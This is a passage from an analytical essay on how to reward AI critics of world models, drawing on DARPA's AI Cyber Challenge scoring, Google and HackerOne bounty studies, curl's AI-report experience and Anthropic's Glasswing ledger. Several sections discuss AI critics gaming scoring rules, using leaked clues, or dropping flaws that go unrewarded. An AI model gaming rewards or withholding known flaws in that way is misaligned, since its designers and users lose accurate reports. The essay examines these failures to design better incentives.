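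The full system scored 78.4 per cent on a measure that compares its number of actions with a human player's, and completed 20 of the 25 public games. Without the uncertainty counts, it scored 58.2 per cent and completed 12 games. Its score fell most in games where it never discovered a mechanism it needed and kept repeating familiar actions. Trying objects at random did not make up for removing the counts. However, the counts don't reflect how important each uncertainty is, and in some games the system used actions on uncertainties unrelated to the goal.

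These counts guide a language model while it plays but do not train it. They could still serve as a reward for a critic of world models written as code, at least in deterministic settings. Courtis and colleagues caution that a model that agrees with every past observation may still be wrong about objects the system has not encountered.

### Access to the real environment

All these adversaries can try almost anything in the true environment and see what happens. Minecraft restarts after a disaster, and Aguilar Martín could simulate 30,000 random runs to measure how often the cart hit the wall. Even at the measured collision rate of 0.0114, it takes about 260 random runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a collision. For the pump, each run might be a day of a patient's life, and the equivalent of a collision might be dangerously low blood sugar. The planner would find the flaw in fewer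 runs, but it would do so by harming the patient.

A critic of a high-stakes model usually can't experiment freely on the real system, so it has to use substitutes. It can search existing patient records for bad predictions, but the records cover only what patients and earlier pumps have done. It can experiment freely in a more detailed simulator, but when the two models disagree, the simulator may be the one that is wrong, and both may omit the effect of alcohol. It can also propose measurements that a clinic could ethically make, and earn a reward if the results contradict the model.

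Prediction error also gives the critic no reason to examine the specification, so flaws such as the repeated 14-minute lows would go unreported.

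## A scored competition: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In a competition, people design their flaw-finders to do well under the scoring rules, whereas the rewards in the training experiments changed a model's parameters. The largest competition of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help.

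Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in summer 2025. Their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on copies of real programs written in C and Java. The organisers had planted flaws in most of the copies, and flaws already in the programs counted too. The sponsors gave each team up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. Unspent money earned no points, so teams had little reason to give up a search to save money. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

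### What earned points

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An input that reliably crashes the program | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| A patch that removes a flaw | 3 to 6 | 0 |
| A verdict on a bug report from the organisers | 0.5 to 1 | 0 |
| A bundle linking a crash, a patch or a report about the same flaw | up to 7 | down to −4 |

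A submission's value fell steadily from full points when the challenge opened to half by the deadline, 6 or 12 hours later. A crash submitted halfway through earned 1.5 points.

A bundle of a crash and its patch earned half their combined value. A system that immediately submitted a crash, a patch and the bundle therefore earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points for one flaw, compared with 2 for the crash alone. If it bundled the crash with a patch for a different flaw, it lost 4 points. The points did not depend on how severe a flaw was or how hard it was to find.

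When a team submitted several crashes for the same flaw, only the last one earned points, so a late duplicate could reduce the crash's value by almost half. Extra crashes did not count as errors, but duplicate patches did, because they waste a maintainer's time.

A system that did nothing would have scored zero in the AI Cyber Challenge. This scoring was an improvement on that of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that one competitor in the earlier contest calculated that a do-nothing entry would have finished third.

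### The accuracy multiplier

The organisers multiplied each team's points on a challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. The multiplier is 0.9999 when r is 0.9, about 0.94 when r is 0.5 and 0.87 when r is 0.4.

Suppose a system submits ten correct crashes on one challenge, at 2 points each, and then starts guessing. One guess in ten is right:

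| Submissions | Accurate | Points before multiplier | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten correct crashes | 10 of 10 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Plus ten guesses | 11 of 20 | 22 | 0.959 | 21.1 |
| Plus ten more | 12 of 30 | 24 | 0.870 | 20.9 |
| Plus ten more | 13 of 40 | 26 | 0.792 | 20.6 |

The first batch of guesses raises the score, and the next two do not. If one guess in ten kept succeeding, the score would fall to a minimum of about 20.5, then rise to 22.1 after 100 guesses, because at that success rate the multiplier never falls below 0.34 while the points keep growing. A real challenge would run out of flaws first, since challenges averaged only 1.3 planted flaws.

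The penalty for a false alarm also depends on how many points the system has already earned. After ten correct crashes, the system loses about a thousandth of a point for the first wrong one. After one correct crash, it loses 0.125 points, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of success is above about 6 per cent. A system with no points on a challenge loses nothing by guessing wrongly, though its errors will reduce the value of anything it finds later. If a critic of the insulin pump were scored this way, it would lose nothing for false alarms on a document with no flaws, where every report is a false alarm.

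A system could check that an input caused a crash before submitting it, because the organisers gave teams the harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to the software under test. The multiplier mattered more for patches, because a system could not see all the tests its patch had to pass.

### Results

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). They also found 18 flaws that had not been planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower rates of 77 and 61 per cent because it uses the original count of 70 planted flaws.

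Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis in *SoK*. They had access to the competition database and the systems' code. Many of them belonged to the winning team, and others to the organisers or two rival teams. They count 25 natural flaws, 12 of which the systems patched. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, reports that a security company later reproduced and confirmed 27 issues from the competition. The counts probably differ because of continued checking and different ways of grouping crashes.

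The sources also disagree about the number of challenges. DARPA's results page refers to 63 challenges, but 63 is the number of planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 53 challenges, of which 48 were scored. The other five had no harness. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, also gives 48. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), by the fourth-placed team, gives a total of 60.

Together, the seven systems found 86 per cent of the planted flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, had 43 accepted crashes, so it proved at most 68 per cent of them. Nobody knows what share of the natural flaws the systems found.

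The planted flaws may also have been easier than natural ones. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, called the ones planted in curl fairly straightforward. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 using a standard fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of altered inputs, without a language model.

### Accuracy by team

Zhang and colleagues give these figures, which leave out duplicate crashes:

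| Team | Final score | Crashes submitted (accurate) | Patches submitted (accurate) | Points lost to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 (100%) | 37 (84%) | 0.1% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 31 (90%) | 24 (79%) | 0.3% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 55 (62%) | 63 (32%) | 7.2% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 35 (80%) | 60 (23%) | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 31 (90%) | 11 (100%) | 0.1% |
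| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 45 (91%) | 4 (75%) | 0.3% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 (100%) | 3 (33%) | 10.7% |

About half of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's counted submissions were wrong, yet each team lost less than a tenth of its points. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the errors came in bursts on a few challenges. They suspect that the systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

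Even so, the penalty moved Theori from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Theori had about 227 points before the multiplier and lost 16.3 to it, while Trail of Bits had 220.

Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 crashes for one flaw after its main scheduling computer ran out of memory, but they counted as a single crash. Together they earned 1.5 points and did not lower its accuracy. Awarding points once per underlying flaw worked as intended here, though a person reading 1,200 reports would have wanted some penalty for duplicates.

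The scores are a poor measure of how well each system could find flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped gaining many points partway through, possibly because one challenge, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. All seven teams worked under the same rules, so we cannot tell from the final what they would have done under different rules.

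### How the scoring shaped strategy

The points favoured repair over discovery. Teams earned about 42 per cent of all points from patches, 29 per cent from crashes, 26 per cent from bundles and 3 per cent from verdicts. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had 41 accepted crashes, only two fewer than the winner, but finished sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code.

All seven systems submitted crashes immediately, since later submissions earned fewer points and duplicates did not reduce accuracy. The fourth-placed team's slides, o2lab's *defcon aixcc talk*, report that almost all its crashes and patches came within 20 minutes. The time penalty favors flaws that a system can find quickly, but a crash never lost more than half its value, so a long search could still earn points.

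Teams were more careful with patches. Four systems looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop all their known crashes, and Shellphish's waited at least an hour before submitting any. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), three teams, including the winner, never submitted a patch without a crash to prove the flaw. Three others submitted these riskier patches, but only after a delay. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes and also considered how well its earlier patches had done.

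Some of this caution went further than the formula required. A few errors among many correct submissions barely lowered the overall score, but Team Atlanta wrote in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that any false submission would significantly reduce it.

Some teams missed out on points by being too cautious in judging bug reports. The organisers sent out 13 reports, of which 8 described real flaws and 5 did not. Three teams relied mainly on matching a report to a crash they had already found, and never submitted a verdict that a report was wrong. Trail of Bits judged only one report and earned 1 point. 42-b3yond-6ug judged all 13, got 10 right and earned 9.7 points, the most of any team.

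The formula made answering the better choice. Suppose a system has earned 12 points on a challenge from a correct crash, patch and bundle. It loses about 0.05 points for a wrong verdict and gains up to 1 for a right one, so answering raises its expected score at any confidence above about 5 per cent. With only two possible verdicts, the likelier one always has at least a 50 per cent chance of being right.

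### The flaws nobody found

Nine planted flaws went undetected. Zhang and colleagues examined those that neither the competing systems nor their own fuzzer found, and identified two main obstacles to finding them.

One difficulty was building an input through several exact steps. Two flaws in curl could be triggered only by data that had gone through a chain of transformations, such as AES encryption and Base64 encoding, and language models made small mistakes that spoiled the final input. Since curl's maintainer thought the planted flaws were straightforward, the hard part may have been proving these two rather than noticing them. A system that noticed a flaw but could not produce a crash could earn points only by patching it without that proof. The maintainer suspected a different obstacle, the large number of other potential issues that such tools report. One company had recently sent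 him over 600 for curl.

The other obstacle was that some flaws hid others. A test program for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, contained four planted flaws that made it run for too long and two that used up its memory. Once a fuzzer found an easy way to make the program hang, it kept triggering that hang and never reached the deeper flaws. Different hangs also looked almost identical, so the systems' duplicate filters merged them. No team tried temporarily patching the easy flaw and continuing the search.

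Some systems also missed flaws that they should have been able to find. Five overflows in the program shadowsocks differed only by line number, and coarse filters treated them as one. This hurt the systems' scores, whereas submitting a duplicate crash a minute later would have had almost no effect. A flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but systems that tested it only once discarded a valid find.

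Language models helped most when the systems could focus on a recent change. In 32 of the scored challenges, the task was to find flaws that such a change had introduced or exposed. These challenges accounted for 15 of the 22 planted flaws that the competing systems found and the fuzzer missed. Critics of a world model may likewise do better if designers show them what the author has just changed.

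### From crashes to world models

A crash is an unusually good check on a reported flaw, because anyone can run the input again and nobody has to judge how convincing the report is. The closest equivalents for the pump are a contradiction that a solver confirms and a patient record that breaks one of the model's limits. If critics can run the same check before reporting, as the teams could, designers can reasonably penalise false alarms heavily.

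The organisers defined a vulnerability as something that lets a harness reach a crash, so a flaw earned nothing if it caused no crash or was in code that no harness could reach. This definition would not cover a specification that permits repeated 14-minute lows, because that flaw doesn't make anything crash.

Software engineers can widen the definition with sanitizers, tools that stop a program when it does something forbidden, such as reading outside its allotted memory. Automatic checks based on a doctor's verdicts could widen it for the pump too, but again only to dangers the doctor had thought of.

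A system could have found the planted flaws by comparing each program with its public original, so DARPA banned this and audited the results. Some of the planted flaws also contained the word "flag", a convention from hacking contests. A ban would not stop a critic in training from using such clues, so its designers would have to remove them.

Patches were harder to check than crashes. In the semifinal, the organisers tested each patch only against the team's own crash. In the final, a patch had to stop every crash that any team or the organisers had found for the same flaw. Designers could likewise test an author's repairs to a world model against the counterexamples from all the critics.

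Even thorough automatic tests let bad patches through. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two AI patching tools outside the competition, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. A common fault in patches for programs that ran forever was a fixed limit on the number of repetitions, which stopped the hang without fixing its cause.

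## What bug bounty programmes show

Unlike the AI Cyber Challenge, bug bounty programmes sometimes change their payments while hunters are at work. Comparing what hunters find before and after a change gives some idea of its effect.

### Google's reward increase

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which had hardly changed since 2013. The programme sorts flaws into tiers by the product they affect. The maximum reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010 in Tier 0, which covers the products with the widest impact, and stayed the same in Tier 3.

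*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before Google raised its rewards with the six months after. The records cover 957 separate vulnerabilities from 487 people. Finds rose by 37 per cent, from about 35 a month to 48, while the average payment rose by 177 per cent. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of about 0.2, which means that a doubling of payments goes with about 20 per cent more finds.

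The response was much stronger for some kinds of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Change in finds per month | Change in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| "High merit" (exceptional reports) | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about +900% | about +125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

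The Tier 0 figure is striking but very uncertain because it rests on so few flaws. The published shares imply that hunters found about six in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it. Google's reviewers assign the high-merit label, so that figure could change because their habits changed, even if the reports did not.

Severity is how bad an attack is, and tier refers to the product it affects. Hunters found many more flaws in the top tier, but the share of flaws that reviewers rated critical barely changed. Hunters may have moved to the products that now paid best without finding proportionately worse flaws there. Some of that effort probably came from Tier 2, whose share of all flaws found fell by half.

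### Veterans and newcomers

The increase affected both people who already reported flaws to Google and people who had never done so. The existing reporters found more Tier 0 and high-merit flaws than before, which suggests that they could already find such flaws and now thought the search worth the effort.

The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same. But a small group of those who arrived after Google raised its rewards found many more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group came from Google's other bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues suggest that these newcomers may have been more skilled, worked harder for the higher pay, or left other companies' programmes. If they left other programmes, part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense.

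Wang and colleagues distinguish professional hunters, who earn much of their income from bounties, from incidental hunters, who come across a flaw while using a product. Incidental hunters need enough money to make writing the report worthwhile, but paying them more than that does not lead them to find more flaws.

### How much the increase caused

Two other Google programmes, whose posted rewards had not changed, provide a comparison. The number of flaws found through them rose by about 11 per cent over the same period, with no significant change in any type of flaw. Wang and colleagues also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one of about 2.3 flaws a month in Tier 0, but no clear jump in the total.

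The 37 per cent increase is the weakest result. In October 2024 Google moved its cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards, and the publicity may have attracted reports. Cloud flaws had made up about 40 per cent of the total. When Wang and colleagues left them out, the overall increase disappeared, though the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remained. In December a large grant to top hunters drew them away from ordinary bounty work, which may have hidden part of the effect.

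Another problem with the elasticities is that average payments can change a great deal for reasons other than posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, they rose by 76 per cent although the posted rewards had not changed. Wang and colleagues also cannot rule out changes in the number of flaws available to find. They ended the main study in December 2024 because AI tools and new rewards at other companies made 2025 much harder to interpret.

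### An earlier estimate from HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated that the number of valid reports on HackerOne has an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2 with respect to bounty size. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of individual programmes from 2014 to 2020. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and doubling its bounty would add about half a report. They concluded that hunters work largely for reasons other than money, such as experience, reputation or altruism.

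This is close to Google's overall figure of 0.2, so the two studies disagree much less than the elasticity of 7 suggests. Sridhar and Ng counted every valid report equally and had no measure of severity. If hunters had reported two serious flaws instead of two mild ones, the count would have stayed the same. For this reason, Sridhar and Ng thought they had probably underestimated the elasticity. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners care least about the size of the bounty and the best hunters care most, which fits the small group of productive newcomers at Google.

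Other differences may matter too. The median bounty in the HackerOne data was $367, while Google paid about $1,500 on average even before the increase. Sridhar and Ng compared many companies over several years, whereas Wang and colleagues studied a single large change.

Both studies suggest that a general pay rise leads to few extra finds. Google's results also suggest that a larger rise for one kind of flaw moves effort towards it. A general rise may have no effect on a model in training. Many training procedures rescale rewards, so doubling every bounty changes nothing unless the designers subtract something else, such as a penalty for computing use, from the same reward. Raising one bounty relative to the others changes what training reinforces. The other flaws may then get less attention, as the fall in Tier 2's share suggests.

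### Curl without a bounty

AI tools have since made reports very easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had run a bug bounty with HackerOne since April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that it would stop on 31 January 2026, in the hope of reducing junk reports. The curl project moved its security reports to GitHub but decided within weeks that this was a mistake. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

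By April the junk reports had stopped, but Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Almost all of them showed signs of AI use. Between 15 and 16 per cent described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the surge. Stenberg expected curl to publish a record of nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2026.

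Better language models, rather than the end of the bounty, probably explain most of the improvement in quality. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. Still, the case shows that a project can receive a great many valid reports without paying for them, as Sridhar and Ng's results would suggest.

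By autumn the problem was the number of good reports. Stenberg described curl's main maintainers as overloaded, and since 26 October the project has handled minor vulnerabilities in public so that others can help. Reviewing each report still takes as much work as before. Stenberg also complained that AI-written reports are repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Designers of an AI critic could encourage brevity by reducing its reward for each minute a report takes to read.

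### Rules against bad reports

Platforms and companies that kept their bounties have made it harder to submit reports. Oyama and colleagues list these measures:

| Organisation | Rule |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Since May 2026, every report needs a working demonstration |
| Immunefi | New hunters may file one report a day until one earns a payment |
| Code4rena | Hunters with a poor record face stricter limits on submissions |
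| Cantina | Hunters pay a deposit, which they lose for spam but not for an honest mistake |
| Sherlock | Since 2023, hunters receive no payout until they reach a minimum number and share of valid reports |
| Bugcrowd | Since March 2026, mass submission of low-effort reports leads to a permanent ban |
| Node.js, on HackerOne | New hunters without a track record cannot submit at all |

Bugcrowd said its queue had grown by 334 per cent in three weeks. An older way to limit reports is to run a private programme, which hunters can join only by invitation. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports.

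Several of these rules are based on the hunter's record instead of the report. Designers could similarly use a critic's record to decide which reports a doctor reads first. Banning a critic makes less sense, because designers can retrain it or return to an earlier version. Cantina's distinction between spam and honest mistakes might be easier to apply to an AI critic than to a person, because designers who log the critic's work can see whether it tested a suspicion before reporting it.

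Nobody appears to have measured how many valid reports these rules have kept out, but there are some signs that they have kept out at least a few. GitGuardian earned nothing for the leaked keys it reported. Stenberg acknowledged, months before ending curl's bounty, that even a lower reward makes a programme less attractive to some highly skilled hunters. In a survey of 1,698 leading HackerOne hunters, cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly a quarter had withheld a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. Fear of legal trouble is a different obstacle from a deposit or a cap, but the survey shows that people who have found a flaw may decide not to report it.

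### Finding outruns fixing

The largest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in important software with its Claude models. Anthropic publishes a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a digital fingerprint of the flaw's details, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic has not changed them.

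The security company VulnCheck examined the ledger as it stood on 2 November 2026. Of 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's finding that 217 of the rest were marked fixed, 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers, and 193 had not yet been reported. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity writes that Anthropic's total of possible flaws had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, while the number marked fixed had grown by 15.

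Anthropic (2026) reports more fixes on its own dashboard for the same date. Of 5,087 reported flaws, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. The ledger and the dashboard list almost the same number of reports, so they must differ in which patches they count, possibly because a flaw's details appear in the ledger only when its disclosure period ends. There was no recorded fix for 88 per cent of the reported flaws on the dashboard and 96 per cent of those in the ledger.

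Anthropic says that patches lag behind finds because they take a long time, and that human review is the main limit. Claude had produced 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic has also sent 3,225 flaws directly to maintainers without that independent review, which leaves some of the reviewing to them. The public figures omit part of the benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that they cover only open-source software, so they exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

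Garrity attributes the rise in duplicates to delay, because the longer a flaw is left, the more likely someone else is to find it. The definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) suggest a different cause. A "duplicate" in the ledger is a flaw that Anthropic's own search found more than once, while a flaw that others already knew about counts as "withdrawn". Duplicates make up 23 per cent of the ledger, so much of the reviewing problem may come from one group of models reporting the same flaws repeatedly.

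A bounty for each verified flaw would give a critic no reason to slow down when the author or the doctor falls behind. Curl can release a new version while minor bugs wait to be fixed, but a proof about the insulin pump may not hold for real patients until the exercise clause is corrected. If that cannot be done quickly, the designers could limit the proof to patients at rest and have the pump hand over control during exercise.

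### One set of reports, two success rates

A disagreement over curl shows how much a critic's measured precision depends on the checker. In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities if their maintainers ask for it. Curl joined, and on 5 November it received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts:

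| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

The last report recommended a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner's precision was 11 per cent if the checker accepts only vulnerabilities, and 91 per cent if it accepts any real bug. Curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

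On the dashboard, Anthropic reports that 94.2 per cent of the flaws reviewed by outside firms were real. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach. VulnCheck cites curl's early rejections as a reason to doubt the figure, but most of the rejected reports described real bugs, so curl's rejection rate doesn't measure how many were real. Training a critic on the firms' standard would do little to teach it which bugs matter to curl.

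Stenberg says many AI-written reports describe strange combinations of options that no real user would choose, and he now wants to reject more of them. Yet the same scanner had earlier helped an Anthropic researcher find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years, a memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The attack needs an upload of about the right size, a particular pattern of memory use and several other conditions, so Stenberg considers success unlikely. A rule for rejecting far-fetched combinations would still have to accept a report of this vulnerability.

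### Reproducing a flaw

Bounty programmes can require an exploit that anyone can rerun. Producing one used to take a skilled hunter a lot of work, so the requirement also kept the number of reports down. Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. The requirement can still exclude invented flaws, but it no longer does much to limit reports of real but trivial ones.

A demonstration also doesn't show whether a flaw matters. Someone at curl has to decide whether a strange combination of options could hurt a user, much as a doctor has to decide whether repeated 14-minute lows could hurt a patient. A flaw in a world model may be impossible even to demonstrate, because nobody can rerun a patient's overdose.

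The test of whether a real user would ever meet the flaw also needs care when applied to world models. A planner may go directly to a situation that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches, as happened with the cart and the missing wall. Designers should therefore ask how likely the system under review is to reach such a situation, as well as how often patients do.

### Differences between hunters

Human bug bounty programmes benefit from having many kinds of people. Sridhar and Ng cite figures in which the top 7 per cent of HackerOne's hunters submitted nearly 40 per cent of the valid reports. Google's newcomers included a few unusually good hunters. A higher reward can attract such people. If AI critics are all identical, a higher reward cannot add a new skill to the group, though it may lead training to develop one that they already use occasionally.

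Designers can get some variety by inviting outside companies to submit reports from their own critics, or by giving critics different tools and records, but they may get less than they hope for. Stenberg has noticed that curl now receives duplicate reports that match in more detail than human reports ever did, presumably because the bug hunters use similar models. If so, human bounty programmes are also losing some of the variety that made them useful.

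### The choice to take part

A bug hunter can ignore a programme, move to another or sell a flaw elsewhere. Wang and colleagues note that brokers who buy exploits offer far more than bounty programmes for the few kinds of exploit they want. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. This may be because criminals pay well for flaws in banks, though banks may also have fewer flaws to find.

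A critic in training cannot choose whether to take part, so deposits, fines and proof requirements cannot drive it away as they do the hunters in Oyama and colleagues' model. But its designers lose the warning that a company may get when hunters complain about a bounty programme's bad rules or stop reporting. A badly rewarded critic keeps producing reports, so its designers may not notice which searches it has stopped making unless they plant flaws to test it.

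People still report flaws to curl without being paid, and those who care about their reputation or about curl's users have a reason to do so. Designers cannot count on a critic to have such motives. It may have learned to point out flaws before it was rewarded for doing so, but further training can weaken that habit, much as imitation damaged the SymCE critic's ability to recognise true theorems. If training rewards a critic only for flaws that a program can confirm, its designers should not assume that it will still mention the others.
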